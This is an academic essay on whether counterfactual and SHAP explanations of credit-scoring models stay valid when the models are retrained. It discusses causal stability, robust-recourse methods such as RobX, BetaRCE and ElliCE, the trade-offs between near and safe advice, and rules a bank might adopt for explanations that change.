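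Ylikoski and Kuorikoski list insensitivity to background conditions as the first of five explanatory virtues. Blanchard and colleagues interpret this as breadth, meaning that the same answer should be right in a larger range of circumstances. Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, also wants to measure depth by the range of circumstances that an explanation identifies as leaving the outcome unchanged. A nearest counterfactual identifies some of these circumstances, because it implies that no smaller change would alter the outcome.

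### Do people prefer stable causes?

Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships*, tested this preference in three online experiments. In the first, 182 people imagined being scientists on a fictional planet. In one story, they investigated whether eating yona plants gave lizard-like animals called zelmos sore antennas. In a trial with 200 zelmos, eating yonas raised the share with sore antennas by about 40 percentage points. A second trial, with 400 zelmos, compared those that drank salty water with those that drank fresh water.

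In the stable version of the story, yonas had an effect of about 40 points with either kind of water. In the unstable version, the effect was more than 80 points with salty water and almost zero with fresh water, so the average effect was about the same. Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with a claim that did not mention water, such as "eating yonas causes their antennas to become sore." Agreement was much lower in the unstable version. The difference between versions accounted for 48% of the variation in ratings left after setting aside the other factors in the analysis.

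In a second experiment, with 393 people, Vasilyeva and colleagues tested whether participants might have objected to the unstable claim only because it was false of half the animals. They varied the share of the population that met the condition needed for the effect (30%, 50% or 70%), while keeping the average effect at 31 points. People still preferred the stable claims, and the strength of this preference did not differ reliably between the three groups.

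The third experiment used a realistic story about an imaginary trial in which folate supplements doubled average bone density. Some participants read that the supplements worked equally well for people with either of two common gene variants. Others read that the supplements worked for only one variant, which about half of people have. The second group agreed less strongly that folate increases bone density, by about half a standard deviation. They were also 0.42 standard deviations less willing to consider taking it themselves, but no less interested in a free brochure or in joining a trial. Vasilyeva and colleagues analyzed results from 201 people after excluding another 119 who had failed a memory check.

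Vasilyeva and colleagues argue that because the expected benefit of folate was the same in both stories, people seem to value stability for more than that benefit. But equal average gains need not be equally valuable. If folate helps only half the people who take it, it must triple their bone density to double the average. Going from double to triple is probably worth less than going from normal to double, so cautious participants had an ordinary reason to prefer the stable effect.

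Some participants rated claims about one zelmo, Timmy, without knowing which water he had drunk, whereas a bank that keeps proper records knows which version of its model refused an applicant. Other participants rated claims that stated the condition, such as "For zelmos who drank salty water, eating yonas causes their antennas to become sore". They agreed with these more in the unstable version, where the effect among those zelmos was stronger. So people seem to dislike claims that leave out an important condition more than they dislike effects that depend on one.

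### Is the model version a background condition?

A change in temperature doesn't change how rocks affect bottles, but retraining a model replaces the function that links applicants to decisions. One could therefore compare the model to a law of nature. Nobody thinks worse of Newton's explanation of the tides because it would fail if gravity worked differently.

The comparison overstates the model's status. Background changes often alter the relation that a claim describes, as moving from Earth to Mars alters the relation between the height an object falls from and the time it takes to land. We also don't need to decide whether the model counts as a law. In a later post, *Invariance*, Woodward notes that a generalization can be relatively invariant without looking like a law.

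Blanchard and colleagues, following Woodward, count a condition as background if the variables in a claim carry no explicit information about whether it holds. By this definition, the status of the model version depends on how the bank words its explanation. "This bank would have granted the loan" doesn't mention a version, so the version is a background condition. "Version 1 would have granted the loan" does mention it. The choice can be written as

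$$y = [A(D, s)](x)$$

where x is the applicant's data, y is the decision, and A is the learning algorithm, which turns the training data D and the random seed s into a model. An explanation of one model holds D and s fixed. An explanation of the bank's lending practice has to allow them to vary.

The two explanations in the loan example show the difference. Suppose version 1 grants a loan if income minus 1.875 times debt is at least £22,500, and version 2 if income minus 3 times debt is at least £12,000. Both refuse our applicant and, with the usual spreads, yield the two explanations she received.

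| Income and debt | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 and £12,000 (her application) | Refuses | Refuses |
| £45,000 and £12,000 | Grants | Refuses |
| £30,000 and £6,000 | Refuses | Grants |
| £48,000 and £12,000 | Grants | Grants |

If the bank has to explain what version 1 did, retraining is irrelevant. The background conditions are then the applicant's other details, and the explanation is very sensitive to them because a nearest counterfactual lies right at the decision boundary. For example, if she had owed £12,100, version 1 would have refused her even at £45,000.

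If the bank has to explain its lending practice, retraining matters a great deal. Lenders retrain routinely, so a new version is an ordinary change, unlike a steel barrier suddenly appearing in front of the bottle. The claim that this bank would have granted the applicant the loan at £45,000 is false under version 2. She could fairly complain that the bank left out a condition its explanation depended on.

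Even then, Woodward's account supports her complaint less than it first seems to. For the claim that her low income caused the refusal, statement 1 is "with an income of £30,000, she is refused", which is true under both versions, and statement 2 is "with an income of £45,000, she is not refused", which is true only under version 1. A counterfactual explanation reports statement 2, and Woodward thinks that statement's sensitivity matters less. His account therefore gives more support to stable reasons, such as a low income, than to stable counterfactuals. But he offers it mainly as a description of how people judge causes, so it can't settle what a bank ought to tell its customers.

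Values also affect which background changes people consider. In *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, Knobe describes Samantha, who is illiterate because her racist society denies education to people with dark skin. Her genes make a difference to whether she can read, but most people would refuse to call them the cause. They think of a society without racism, however unlikely, because it would be better. Woodward replies that values influence which changes people consider, but whether the relation would survive a given change is objective.

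Similarly, if version 1 refused someone a loan because of her age and version 2 ignored age, many people would blame version 1 rather than her age.

### If models are mathematics

All of this assumes that an applicant's income can cause a model's output. In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman argues that, strictly speaking, it cannot. A trained model approximates a mathematical function, and software is an abstract specification that many computers can run. Electrical processes in the bank's computer cause a refusal to appear on a screen, but explanation methods are meant to describe the function, not these processes.

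If he is right, it is a mathematical fact that version 1 gives "refuse" for an income of £30,000 and a debt of £12,000. No change in circumstances could alter that, so it may seem that such a fact cannot be more or less stable.

Buijsman still treats the output as depending on the input, and the learned function as depending on the training data and procedure. He bases the direction of this dependence on the order in which a computer carries out the steps. In *Plumbing metaphysical explanatory depth*, Emmerson (2022) similarly extends Hitchcock and Woodward's idea of depth to non-causal explanations.

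A statement's stability can then mean the size of the set in which it holds. Under version 1, an income of £60,000 is enough for anyone who owes up to £20,000, while £45,000 is enough only for those who owe up to £12,000. The statement about £60,000 is therefore more stable, which can be checked with arithmetic alone. Stability can also mean how often the statement would hold across the data sets and seeds that the bank might have used. This is close to the probabilistic requirement defined earlier, which does not involve causes.

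Buijsman's argument weakens the support these experiments give to stable explanations of models, since the experiments tested claims about causes. It has less force against explanations of the bank's practice, because that practice involves ordinary events with ordinary causes. Employees decide when to retrain the model and what data to use, and the bank sends refusal letters.

Mathematics also offers a very stable kind of explanation, which Buijsman calls explanation by constraint. His example is a theorem that, except in special cases, no risk score can satisfy three common definitions of fairness between groups at once. Retraining therefore cannot remove the conflict. A bank might similarly require every version of its model to reject anyone whose card debt exceeds a third of their income. Our applicant's card debt is 40% of her income, so every version would have to reject her. That explanation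 would be stable and informative, but the bank can give it only if it has such a rule.

### The cost in precision

Without a rule like that, a stable explanation is usually less precise. Woodward notes that more specifically worded claims are more sensitive. Suzy's throw would have shattered the bottle in many circumstances, but produced exactly this pattern of broken glass in very few. In the same way, a general reason such as low income can still hold after the model changes, even if an exact figure such as £45,000 no longer does.

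Hitchcock and Woodward describe a related conflict between depth and accuracy. A simple formula may predict a plant's height well from the water and fertiliser it receives. A theory that includes many more influences on growth explains more but may predict that plant's height less accurately.

For our applicant, the smallest change that would satisfy both versions is to an income of £40,000 and a debt of about £9,300. Its distance is about 1.67, compared with 1.5 for the nearest counterfactual under either version alone. The change is therefore 11% larger, and it involves two features instead of one. Someone who mistook it for the nearest counterfactual would also misjudge version 1's decision boundary. Adding more versions could not make the required change smaller.

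Blanchard and colleagues think the choice between a broad causal claim and one that gives better guidance should depend on the claim's purpose. They imagine a treatment that usually works for patients with one gene variant but has unpredictable, sometimes harmful effects in patients with another. The broad claim that the treatment causes recovery includes everyone it might help. Restricting the claim to the first variant leaves out some of those people but makes it a safer guide for a doctor who wants to avoid harm.

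The case for guidance is strong when a bank explains a single past decision. The bank knows which version of the model made the decision, so it can say "the model we used on 3 March would have granted you the loan with an income of £45,000". The date makes clear that the explanation applies to that version, without making it less precise. Breadth would serve a regulator better if she wanted to know how the bank treats applicants with low incomes and high debts from one year to the next, since a figure that was true only in March would not help her much.

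## When the explanation is advice to act on

An applicant cannot rely on an explanation dated 3 March to learn what will get her a loan in the autumn, because the bank may be using another model by then.

### The delay between advice and action

Ferrario and Loi (2020), in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events*, argue that researchers had neglected the delay between receiving advice and completing it. Others had asked for advice that respects cause and effect, that the person can carry out and that requires only a few changes. Advice can meet all these requirements when the bank gives it and still fail, because the bank retrains its model while the applicant is following the advice. Ferrario and Loi call it an "unfortunate counterfactual event" when an applicant follows all the advice and the retrained model still rejects her.

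They assume, for simplicity, that the person comes back with exactly the recommended details, so in their scheme only retraining can make the advice fail. Virgolin and Fracaros (2023), in *On the robustness of sparse counterfactual explanations to adverse perturbations*, study the opposite case, where the model stays the same but events outside the person's control, such as inflation, leave her short of the target.

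Ferrario and Loi also say the retrained model has failed to learn the counterfactual and so gives "a wrong outcome". But if borrowers on £45,000 have begun to default more often, the second refusal may be sound, even though the applicant has still wasted her effort.

She wastes her effort only if the old advice has stopped working, so she needs advice that still works, even if the new version would advise something different. If the bank had told her to earn £48,000, which both versions in the earlier table accept, she would get the loan under version 2, even though that version would have recommended a slightly smaller change, cutting her debt by £6,000.

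### Building stability in

Dutta and colleagues look for signs of stability in the present model. Their score for a candidate, the average output nearby minus its standard deviation, guides the search in RobX:

1. Find a counterfactual by any ordinary method.
2. Draw 1,000 random points around it and compute its score. If the score reaches a threshold τ, stop.
3. If not, find the nearest real cases in the records that the model approves and that pass the same test.
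4. Move the counterfactual towards each of these cases in steps, repeating the test after every step, until it passes.
5. Return whichever result is closest to the applicant.

Suppose the average output is 0.70 around each of two candidates, but the standard deviation is 0.05 around the first and 0.20 around the second. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives scores of 0.65 and 0.50, so only the first candidate passes a threshold of 0.6.

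For a real case that passes the test, Dutta and colleagues prove that the probability of a refusal after retraining is at most

$$\frac{V^2}{V^2 + (\tau - 0.5)^2}$$

where V is an upper limit on the standard deviation of the output at that point across retrained models. With τ = 0.7 and V = 0.1 the bound is 20%, and with V = 0.05 it is 6%. The proof assumes that retrained models give the point an average output above its score, and the bank cannot estimate V without retraining. The bound also covers only real cases from the records, whereas RobX often stops at a point on the way to one.

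Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, adapt the score to neural networks. For a candidate x′ with k random neighbours xᵢ and a model m, their practical version is

$$\hat{R}(x') = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(m(x_i) - |m(x') - m(x_i)|\big)$$

A neighbour with a higher output than the candidate adds m(x′), the candidate's own output, to the sum, and a neighbour with a lower output adds m(x′) minus twice the shortfall. The score is therefore the candidate's output minus twice the average shortfall, counting neighbours with higher outputs as zero. If the candidate has an output of 0.8, half its neighbours have 0.6 and the rest have at least 0.8, the average shortfall is 0.1 and the score is 0.6. Because a network's output changes smoothly with its input, a computer can calculate which direction to move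 the candidate to raise the score fastest.

Their theorem uses a stricter score, which replaces the difference in outputs with γ times the distance to each neighbour, where γ is an upper limit on the slope of any of the models. They scale features to lie between 0 and 1 and draw neighbours with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 20 features, the average distance is about 0.44, so if γ is 1, the average output nearby must exceed 0.94 for the theorem to offer any assurance. The theorem also assumes that each new model's average output around the candidate stays close to the old model's, which is much of what the applicant wants to know.

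Stępka and colleagues test the advice on possible future models instead. Their method, BetaRCE, works as follows:

1. The bank lists the changes it expects, such as a new random start or resampled data, and trains a set of models with them.
2. It takes a counterfactual from any method and counts how many of these models approve it.
3. It turns the count into a cautious estimate of the probability that the advice will survive.
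4. If the estimate is below the required probability, the search tests random points at growing distances from the counterfactual until at least one passes. It then returns the passing point closest to the original counterfactual.

Step 3 uses a beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability. Both parameters start at 0.5. Each approval adds 1 to the first parameter, and each refusal adds 1 to the second. The cautious estimate is the value that the true probability exceeds with, say, 95% confidence. If 32 out of 32 models approve, the estimate is about 94%, and if 31 approve, it is about 88%. The bank would need about 190 models, all approving, to certify a survival rate of 99%. It could use the same models for every applicant.

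The search weakens this guarantee a little, because it tests many candidates against the same models and one may pass by luck. On HELOC with resampled data, 88% of the counterfactuals survived, short of the 90% that Stępka and colleagues had required. They attribute the gap to the confidence level, but repeated testing may also have contributed. More seriously, the guarantee covers only the changes on the bank's list. For example, the bank can't learn how a recession would change next year's model by resampling this year's records.

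Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, offer a guarantee that does not depend on sampling models. They measure performance by loss instead of accuracy and approximate the Rashomon set of a linear model by an ellipsoid around the best list of weights. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the records determine the weights closely and long where they do not. The lowest score that any model in it gives to x′ is

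$$\hat{\theta}^{\top}x' - \sqrt{2\varepsilon\, x'^{\top}H^{-1}x'}$$

where θ̂ is the best list of weights, ε is the extra loss allowed, and H measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from θ̂. The search returns the point nearest to the applicant for which this lowest score still reaches the threshold. If ε is 0.02 and x′ᵀH⁻¹x′ is 9, the square root is 0.6. In a logistic regression that approves applicants with at least a 50% chance of repaying, the present model would then have to give x′ a chance of about 65%.

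Such advice leads to approval under every model in the ellipsoid, so it meets the strict form of continued validity for that set. This is possible because a linear model cannot reverse its decisions in one small region without changing decisions elsewhere. But the ellipsoid is only an approximation, and it describes models that fit the present records. For neural networks, Turbal and colleagues vary only the last layer, so the guarantee does not cover retraining from a new random start.

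### Choosing between near and safe advice

Suppose the bank finds that 55% of retrained models would approve the applicant at an income of £45,000, and 99% would approve her at £51,000. Suppose also that the loan is worth 40 points to her, where one point is the effort it takes her to earn an extra £1,000 a year, and that she can reapply only once.

| | £45,000 | £51,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 15 | 21 |
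| Chance of approval | 55% | 99% |
| Expected benefit | 22 | 39.6 |
| Expected benefit minus effort | 7 | 18.6 |

The safer advice is clearly better for her. It would also be better for anyone else with the same costs who values the loan enough to make the nearer advice worthwhile. The nearer advice is worthwhile only if the loan is worth more than 15/0.55, or about 27 points, while the safer advice is worthwhile above about 21. In general, if the safer advice raises the chance of success by a larger factor than it raises the cost, it is better for everyone who would follow the nearer advice. Here the chance is 1.8 times as high and the cost is 1.4 times as high.

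Real methods do not always meet this condition. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's comparison on HELOC, RobX's counterfactuals required about 2.2 times as much change as those of the Wachter-style search but were about 1.9 times as likely to survive. If we take distance as a measure of effort, people for whom the loan is only just worth the effort would do better with the advice that requires less change.

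Being able to reapply also favours the nearer advice. If our applicant reaches £45,000 and version 2 refuses her, she only needs to cut her debt by £1,000, a distance of 0.25, so most of her effort still counts. Under Virgolin and Fracaros's definition of robust advice, further action should still be possible, and take little effort, if something goes wrong. Suppose that in the example above, 3 more points of effort would always turn a second refusal into an approval. The nearer advice would then take 15 + 0.45 × 3 = 16.35 points of effort on average, compared with 21 for the safer advice. The safer advice would be preferable only if avoiding the delay and disappointment of a second refusal were worth more than about 10 points of effort to her.

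### Asking too much

Safe advice can also mislead. An applicant who hears that she would have got the loan with an income of £51,000 will probably infer that £45,000 would not have been enough. If £45,000 is the most she can earn, she may give up, although she would have had a 55% chance of getting the loan at that income.

For some people, there may be no safe advice. *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) gives each person a budget, the most she is willing and able to do. There may be no change within her budget that would get her approved by every one of several equally good models. The sets of people the models approve may not even overlap. Jabbari's method then looks for the change within her budget whose lowest score across the models is highest. This may be the best advice available, but the bank could not honestly call it safe.

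The bank can answer much of this objection by giving both figures with their odds. It could tell the applicant that £45,000 would have been enough in March and has about an even chance of being enough next year, while £51,000 will almost certainly be enough. She can then decide whether the greater certainty is worth the extra effort. The odds would depend on the bank's list of likely changes, so the bank should also tell her that a sharp change in the economy could make them wrong.

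### Keeping the promise instead

The bank could also give the nearer advice and honour it even if the model changes, as Wachter and colleagues suggested. In the example, a promise at £45,000 would leave the applicant with 40 − 15 = 25 points, more than the safer advice gives her. The promise would move the risk from her to the bank, which decides when to retrain and can spread its losses over many loans.

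Dutta and colleagues consider a simple version, in which the lender stores every counterfactual it has issued, approves anyone who matches one and uses the new model for everyone else. A million counterfactuals with 20 features each would fit in about 160 megabytes, so storage is a minor problem, although Dutta and colleagues object that this version would need a lot of it.

They also object that the promise could be unfair, because the bank could approve only one of two almost identical applicants, the one whose details matched its earlier advice. But the promise gives the bank a reason to treat the two differently, since that applicant may have spent a year acting on it. A more practical problem is that someone who returns after a year will be a year older and won't match the stored record exactly. The bank would have to promise approval to anyone who meets certain minimum conditions, such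 as an income of at least £45,000 and no new missed payments.

Ferrario and Loi raise a more serious problem. In a sudden recession, a bank that kept all its promises would lend to many people whom its updated model predicts will default. If every bank did so, they argue, the financial system would probably collapse. So they want the bank to state the limits of its promise when it gives the advice. It could set an expiry date, or say that the promise lapses if a public economic index passes a set threshold.

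The bank could also promise to honour a stated share of its advice. In the paper's example, the bank expects to act as its explanation described in 90% of cases, or 70% in certain economic circumstances, and guarantees nothing in others. It would have to publish its method for choosing which promises to keep, or open that method to independent audit. For our applicant, a 90% chance at £45,000 is worth 0.9 × 40 − 15 = 21 points, still slightly more than the safer advice.

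To help the bank keep its promises, Ferrario and Loi suggest adding past counterfactuals to the training data, each labelled with the outcome the bank promised. The new model would then usually approve people who had followed the advice. But nobody has observed whether the people these records describe would repay. If the old model was wrong about them, the new one would learn the same mistake. A separate list of promises would protect applicants without adding invented outcomes to the training data.

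### When advice stands in for an explanation

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, object to treating useful advice as the best kind of explanation. They imagine a bank that refuses a loan to a 65-year-old. She would have got it if she had been five to ten years younger, or if she had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. Her age counted most, and the change in age is the nearest counterfactual. A method that reports only what she can change will give only her debt and income. She will think her finances caused the refusal and may never ask whether the bank was allowed to count her age against her.

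They compare this to a fire that spreads through a block of flats because the landlord used flammable materials in breach of safety regulations. Perhaps the fire would not have spread if the tenants had kept no furniture or books along the walls and had installed several fountain walls, and the tenants could act on this in their next flat. But explaining the fire this way shifts responsibility from the landlord to the tenants.

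Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call the search for a convenient counterfactual "explanation hacking" and liken it to researchers trying one analysis after another until a result looks significant. Methods for finding stable counterfactuals could make such hacking easier, because the bank chooses the threshold and the list of likely changes. The counterfactual about age lies close to the decision boundary, so it might well fail a stability test. The bank could then omit it for what looks like a technical reason.

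As a remedy, they want the bank always to give an explanation that aims at understanding, and to call any separate advice a "recommendation". The 65-year-old would learn from the explanation that her age counted most against her, and from the recommendation what change in her finances would probably get her a loan next year. Only the recommendation would need to still hold after the model is retrained. Like Hinns and colleagues, they want developers to commit to their methods in advance. For a recommendation, those methods should include the stability test.

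Defenders of recourse reply that people need to know how to get what they want so they can plan their lives. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh answer that understanding a decision also helps people plan, even when they learn that an option is closed. If the 65-year-old knows that her age was the main obstacle, she can try another lender before she spends years paying off $50,000. But they admit that they have no method for identifying the main reasons for a decision, and that counterfactual methods may be the wrong tool for it.

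## Weaker requirements that might replace strict stability

Even if the bank keeps its advice separate from its explanation, as Sullivan and Kasirzadeh want, the explanation may still change when the bank retrains its model. Forbidding every such change would be too strict, but with no limit at all the bank could tell people almost anything. Four weaker rules lie in between:

1. Proportion: the explanation changes no more than the model has changed near the applicant.
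2. Agreement: the explanation is the same for a stated share of the models that retraining might plausibly produce.
3. Omission: the bank reports only facts that hold for a stated share of the plausible models, and leaves out the rest.
4. Disclosure: the explanation may change a great deal, but the bank tells the applicant how likely that is.

In symbols, proportion is

$$d\big(g(f,x),\, g(f',x)\big) \le K\,\Delta_x(f,f')$$

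where Δₓ measures how much the model has changed near the applicant x, and K is a constant fixed in advance. Agreement is the probabilistic form of the stability requirement defined earlier. Under omission, the bank may report a statement s only if s is true of the model in use and

$$\Pr_{f' \sim Q}\big[\,s \text{ is true of } f'\,\big] \ge 1-\alpha$$

where Q again covers the plausible models. Under disclosure, the bank has to publish the probability that the explanation would have been different, but it doesn't have to meet any limit.

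A good rule should exclude a method that tells every applicant to earn £45,000. It should also stop the bank from telling an applicant to raise her income one month and cut her debt the next when these are almost equal routes to approval. Both statements are true, but she would wrongly conclude that the bank had changed how it lends.

But the explanation should be allowed to change when the bank corrects a real error. Suppose a software fault recorded the defaults of heavily indebted borrowers from many branches under one branch. The old model refused a customer of that branch but would have approved her loan at any other. The new model, trained on the corrected records, ignores the branch and still refuses her, but because of her debt.

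The last test case is a lending model trained on very noisy data. Clerks have mislabelled so many old loans that the model's income threshold moves by thousands of pounds each time it is retrained. An exact threshold is correct for one version of the model, but the bank shouldn't present it as a settled fact about its lending.

The table shows which rules give the right result if the plausible models include some trained on new samples of records and, for the corrected error, equal numbers trained on the faulty and the corrected records.

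| Case | Proportion | Agreement | Omission | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same explanation for everyone | Wrong | Wrong | Partly right | Wrong |
| Two almost equal routes | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Corrected error | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Very noisy data | Depends on the measure | Right | Right | Right |

### Change in proportion to the model

*Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure of this kind for changes of input. The measure that Laugel and colleagues discussed divides only by the change in the person's details. Agarwal and colleagues object that a model may process two similar people quite differently, so they also divide by the change in the model's output or in the values inside the network. For retraining, only the change in output would work, because the internal values of two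 separately trained networks need not correspond.

A weaker requirement is that explanations change in proportion to the model. Dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model penalises a method for changing its explanations too much, but never for changing them too little, so this test fails to rule out a method that gives everyone the same explanation.

Proportion handles the two routes better. When the income threshold moved by 0.15, the nearest counterfactual moved by 2.9, or 19 times as far. If the threshold had moved only from 2.09 to 2.11, the counterfactual would have moved about 148 times as far as the threshold. No value of K is large enough for every case, so proportion rules out the nearest counterfactual as a method. It allows an explanation that gives both routes with their lengths, because that explanation changes only by the 0.15 that the threshold moved.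 Proportion also allows large changes in explanations for customers of the branch affected by the corrected error, because the model has changed a great deal for them.

With noisy data, the result depends on how the bank measures the change in the model. In the earlier example of flat scores, lowering every score by 0.1 moved the boundary by 0.1 when the weight was 1 and by 0.5 when it was 0.2. If K is 2 and the bank measures the change in scores, a counterfactual that moves by 0.5 breaks the rule. If the bank measures how far the boundary moved, the same counterfactual passes easily.

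SHAP, the feature attribution method from the house-price experiment, satisfies a version of proportion. It divides the difference between the applicant's score and the model's average score among her features. To find the share due to income, SHAP calculates how much the expected score changes when her income becomes known, and averages this change over different sets of features that are already known. It fills in the unknown features with other people's values. If retraining changes no score by more than ε, each expected score also changes by at most ε. The difference between two expected scores then changes by at most 2ε, and so does income's share, which is an average of such differences. Günther and colleagues use this step in a proof about models that simply add up the effects of their features, but it holds for any two models.

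If no score changes by more than 0.03, no SHAP value changes by more than 0.06. For this bound to hold, the score changes must be small for all inputs, not just those near the applicant's, because SHAP mixes her details with other people's. If the average score rises by 0.05 and hers stays the same, her SHAP values must fall by 0.05 in total. Even small changes in the values can alter their order. Suppose income has a value of −0.15 and debt −0.13, and retraining changes them to −0.12 and −0.16. Each moves by only 0.03, but in a letter that gives only the main reason, that reason would change from income to debt.

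### Agreement and the choice of plausible models

Agreement doesn't exclude a constant explanation either. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, suggest a way to exclude one. They divided image data into several parts and, for each part, trained a network on the rest of the data, checking that the networks had similar accuracy. They then compared two networks' explanations for the same image, which at least one of the networks had not seen in training. The explanations should be similar when both networks classified the image correctly and differ when only one did. A constant explanation gets a perfect score on the first test but can do no better than guessing on the second.

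The second test would be harder for a bank to use because it requires the correct answer for each case, and a lender never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. It also excludes pairs in which both models are wrong, so it can miss an error that all the models have learned from the same records.

In the case with two routes, agreement gives the right result if the bank requires a high enough share of models to agree. Suppose the income threshold varies between retrainings with a standard deviation of 0.1 around 2, and the debt threshold stays at 2.1. Income is then the shorter route in about 84% of the retrained models, so an explanation that mentions only income passes if the bank requires 80% agreement but fails if it requires 90%. With noisy data, suppose the income threshold has a standard deviation of £3,000 around £45,000 and the bank treats figures within £1,000 as the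 same. Only about 26% of the models would then agree with a figure of £45,000, so the bank could not use it.

For the corrected error, the explanation is the branch in half the plausible models and the debt in the other half. Neither explanation reaches 90%, so the bank could give neither, although each is true of the model that made the decision. The result also depends on which models the bank includes. The explanation would be the branch for nearly all of them if the bank used only models trained on the faulty records, and the debt if it used only models trained on the corrected records.

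Whoever chooses the set can therefore decide the outcome. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, show how easy this is, although their purpose was to study users. They trained three new versions of a model that predicts whether a mushroom is poisonous, choosing different training samples for each. On 15 mushrooms they also selected, all three versions made the same predictions as the old model. One version always gave the same two main reasons as the old model. The other two shared an average of 60% and 10% of their reasons with it.

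A lender could manipulate the set less obviously by changing the mix of models in it. In Kostrzewa and Zięba's comparison, 96% of the Wachter-style counterfactuals for breast cancer remained valid after small parameter shifts, but only half did after retraining from a new random start. The average validity of these same counterfactuals would be about 91% if nine tenths of the plausible models came from small shifts and one tenth from new starts, but 73% with equal numbers of each.

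The set of models the bank chooses also determines what it is explaining. If the set contains only the current model, the explanation covers only that model. Adding models trained from new random starts extends the explanation to what the bank's training procedure does with these records. Resampling the records extends it to other samples the bank might have collected, and adding next year's borrowers extends it to a changing population. An applicant who wants to contest her refusal needs an explanation based on the narrowest set, while one who plans to reapply needs one based on a much wider set.

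The lender will make this choice by default, since it has the records and pays for the training. A regulator could instead require lenders to use their own previous versions, for example the last ten. These would be hard to manipulate after the fact and would reflect how the lender actually retrains. But the regulator would learn little about a recession from ten versions trained during good years, and all ten might contain the same software fault.

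### Leaving out what is unstable

Omission works best for the applicant with two routes. The bank could report her distance from approval, which is steady at about 2, but that wouldn't tell her what to change. It would be more useful to tell her that an income of £51,500 or a debt of £3,600 would have been enough, which is true both before and after the retraining. The income figure is slightly too cautious for the old model, which required only £50,000.

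With noisy data, the bank would have to leave out much more, because even the distance is unstable when the boundary moves by thousands of pounds. The bank might only be able to say that a low income counted against the applicant. That explanation is disappointing, but an exact figure would give her more confidence than the records justify.

Omission requires statements to be true of the model in use, so the bank could not tell everyone that an income of £45,000 would have been enough. It could still tell everyone that an income of £500,000 and no debts would have been enough, so omission rules out only some constant explanations.

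A rule that omits reasons on which plausible models disagree works worst after an error has been corrected. Suppose the customer asks about her first refusal after the bank has found the fault. Half the plausible models no longer use the faulty branch, so the bank would not mention it, even though it was the main reason for the refusal and the one she most needs to contest the decision. Correcting the models more thoroughly would only give the bank a stronger excuse for not mentioning what the old one did. Omission may suit advice about a future application, but it is a bad rule for explaining a past decision.

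### Telling the recipient

Proposals to measure an explanation's stability and present it to users as a kind of uncertainty have been around for some time, and Bove and colleagues cite several. The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues proposed in October 2026 are a more detailed version. They are meant to make the provider responsible for saying which conclusions follow, since the recipient usually cannot check.

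Besides the card for loan applicants described earlier, Günther and colleagues designed one for a doctor whose software predicts heart disease. In their example, a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. The doctor may assume that other patients of about 43 have similar values. Most of them did for one model, with values between about −0.3 and −0.1, but for another model, patients of nearly the same age had both positive and negative values. The card therefore shows the values for the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. It also shows how much the prediction could rise or fall if only a patient's age changed.

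Günther and colleagues point out that SHAP values can be stable only if the model is, because they add up to the gap between a patient's score and the average score. If each of ten values varies by at most 0.02 among similar patients, their scores can vary by at most 0.2. So if two similar patients' scores differ by 0.3, at least one of their SHAP values must differ by more than 0.02. But a stable model can still have unstable SHAP values, because one value can rise by 0.1 while another falls by 0.1, leaving the score unchanged.

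This condition covers similar patients under one model. The same sum works for retraining if it also allows for a change in the average score. But the doctor's card, like the loan card, would need another line about retraining. For the applicant with two routes, that line might read "Raising income was the shorter route in 84 of 100 retrained versions, and cutting debt was shorter in the other 16."

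To produce such a line, the bank has to retrain the model, because just rerunning the explanation method on the same model could be misleading. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025) describes five networks that predict whether students will pass an online course. The networks differed only in their random seeds and were about 98% accurate on average, with passes and failures weighted equally. A method based on counterfactuals gave the time students spent on videos in week 10 an importance of 0.34 in one network and zero in another. The importance scores varied much less when only the explanation method's random seed changed. Students who received a notice based on that second test would have read that their explanations were stable.

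Disclosure gives the right result in three of the four cases. The applicant with two routes learns about the other route, and the customer of the affected branch can learn that the bank has corrected an error. With noisy data, the notice would warn applicants not to rely on the exact figure. But in the fourth case, the notice would report that a constant explanation had never changed in 100 retrainings, which would make a worthless explanation look dependable. Disclosure therefore needs a separate requirement that the explanation be true and informative. Unlike the other three rules, it also depends on people understanding the notice.

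### How people respond when explanations change

Wang and Yin's experiments are the closest to the bank's situation. Participants recruited online made 30 predictions with a model's help, and for each one they saw the two features that had contributed most to the model's prediction. After 15 predictions, they were told the model was being updated. The updated versions all gave the same recommendations, but their explanations had high, medium or low similarity to the old ones. In one experiment, 361 valid participants made predictions about mushrooms. In two others, with 394 and 412 participants, they predicted whether borrowers would default.

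Participants could often tell that the reasons had changed, especially if they had understood the old model well. Yet Wang and Yin found no reliable effect on how often people followed the model's recommendations. People's feelings about the model changed only in the loan experiments, where they had expectations of their own. When sensible reasons such as income replaced odd ones such as the month of the loan, satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations in the group with the largest change. It fell by 0.39 when the replacement went the other way. Trust rose by 0.27 and fell by 0.20 in the same two cases, though both estimates were also just compatible with no effect.

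People who noticed a larger change in the reasons also tended to think the new model was more accurate. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect any update to be an improvement. If so, a change in the reasons is a poor warning on its own, because some users will take it as a sign of improvement. *Assessing Policy Updates*, a 2025 paper, cites similar research in which users often kept trusting a model after an update had made it worse. It also cites evidence that telling people about an update can help restore trust after a failure, though this is only desirable if the new model is reliable.

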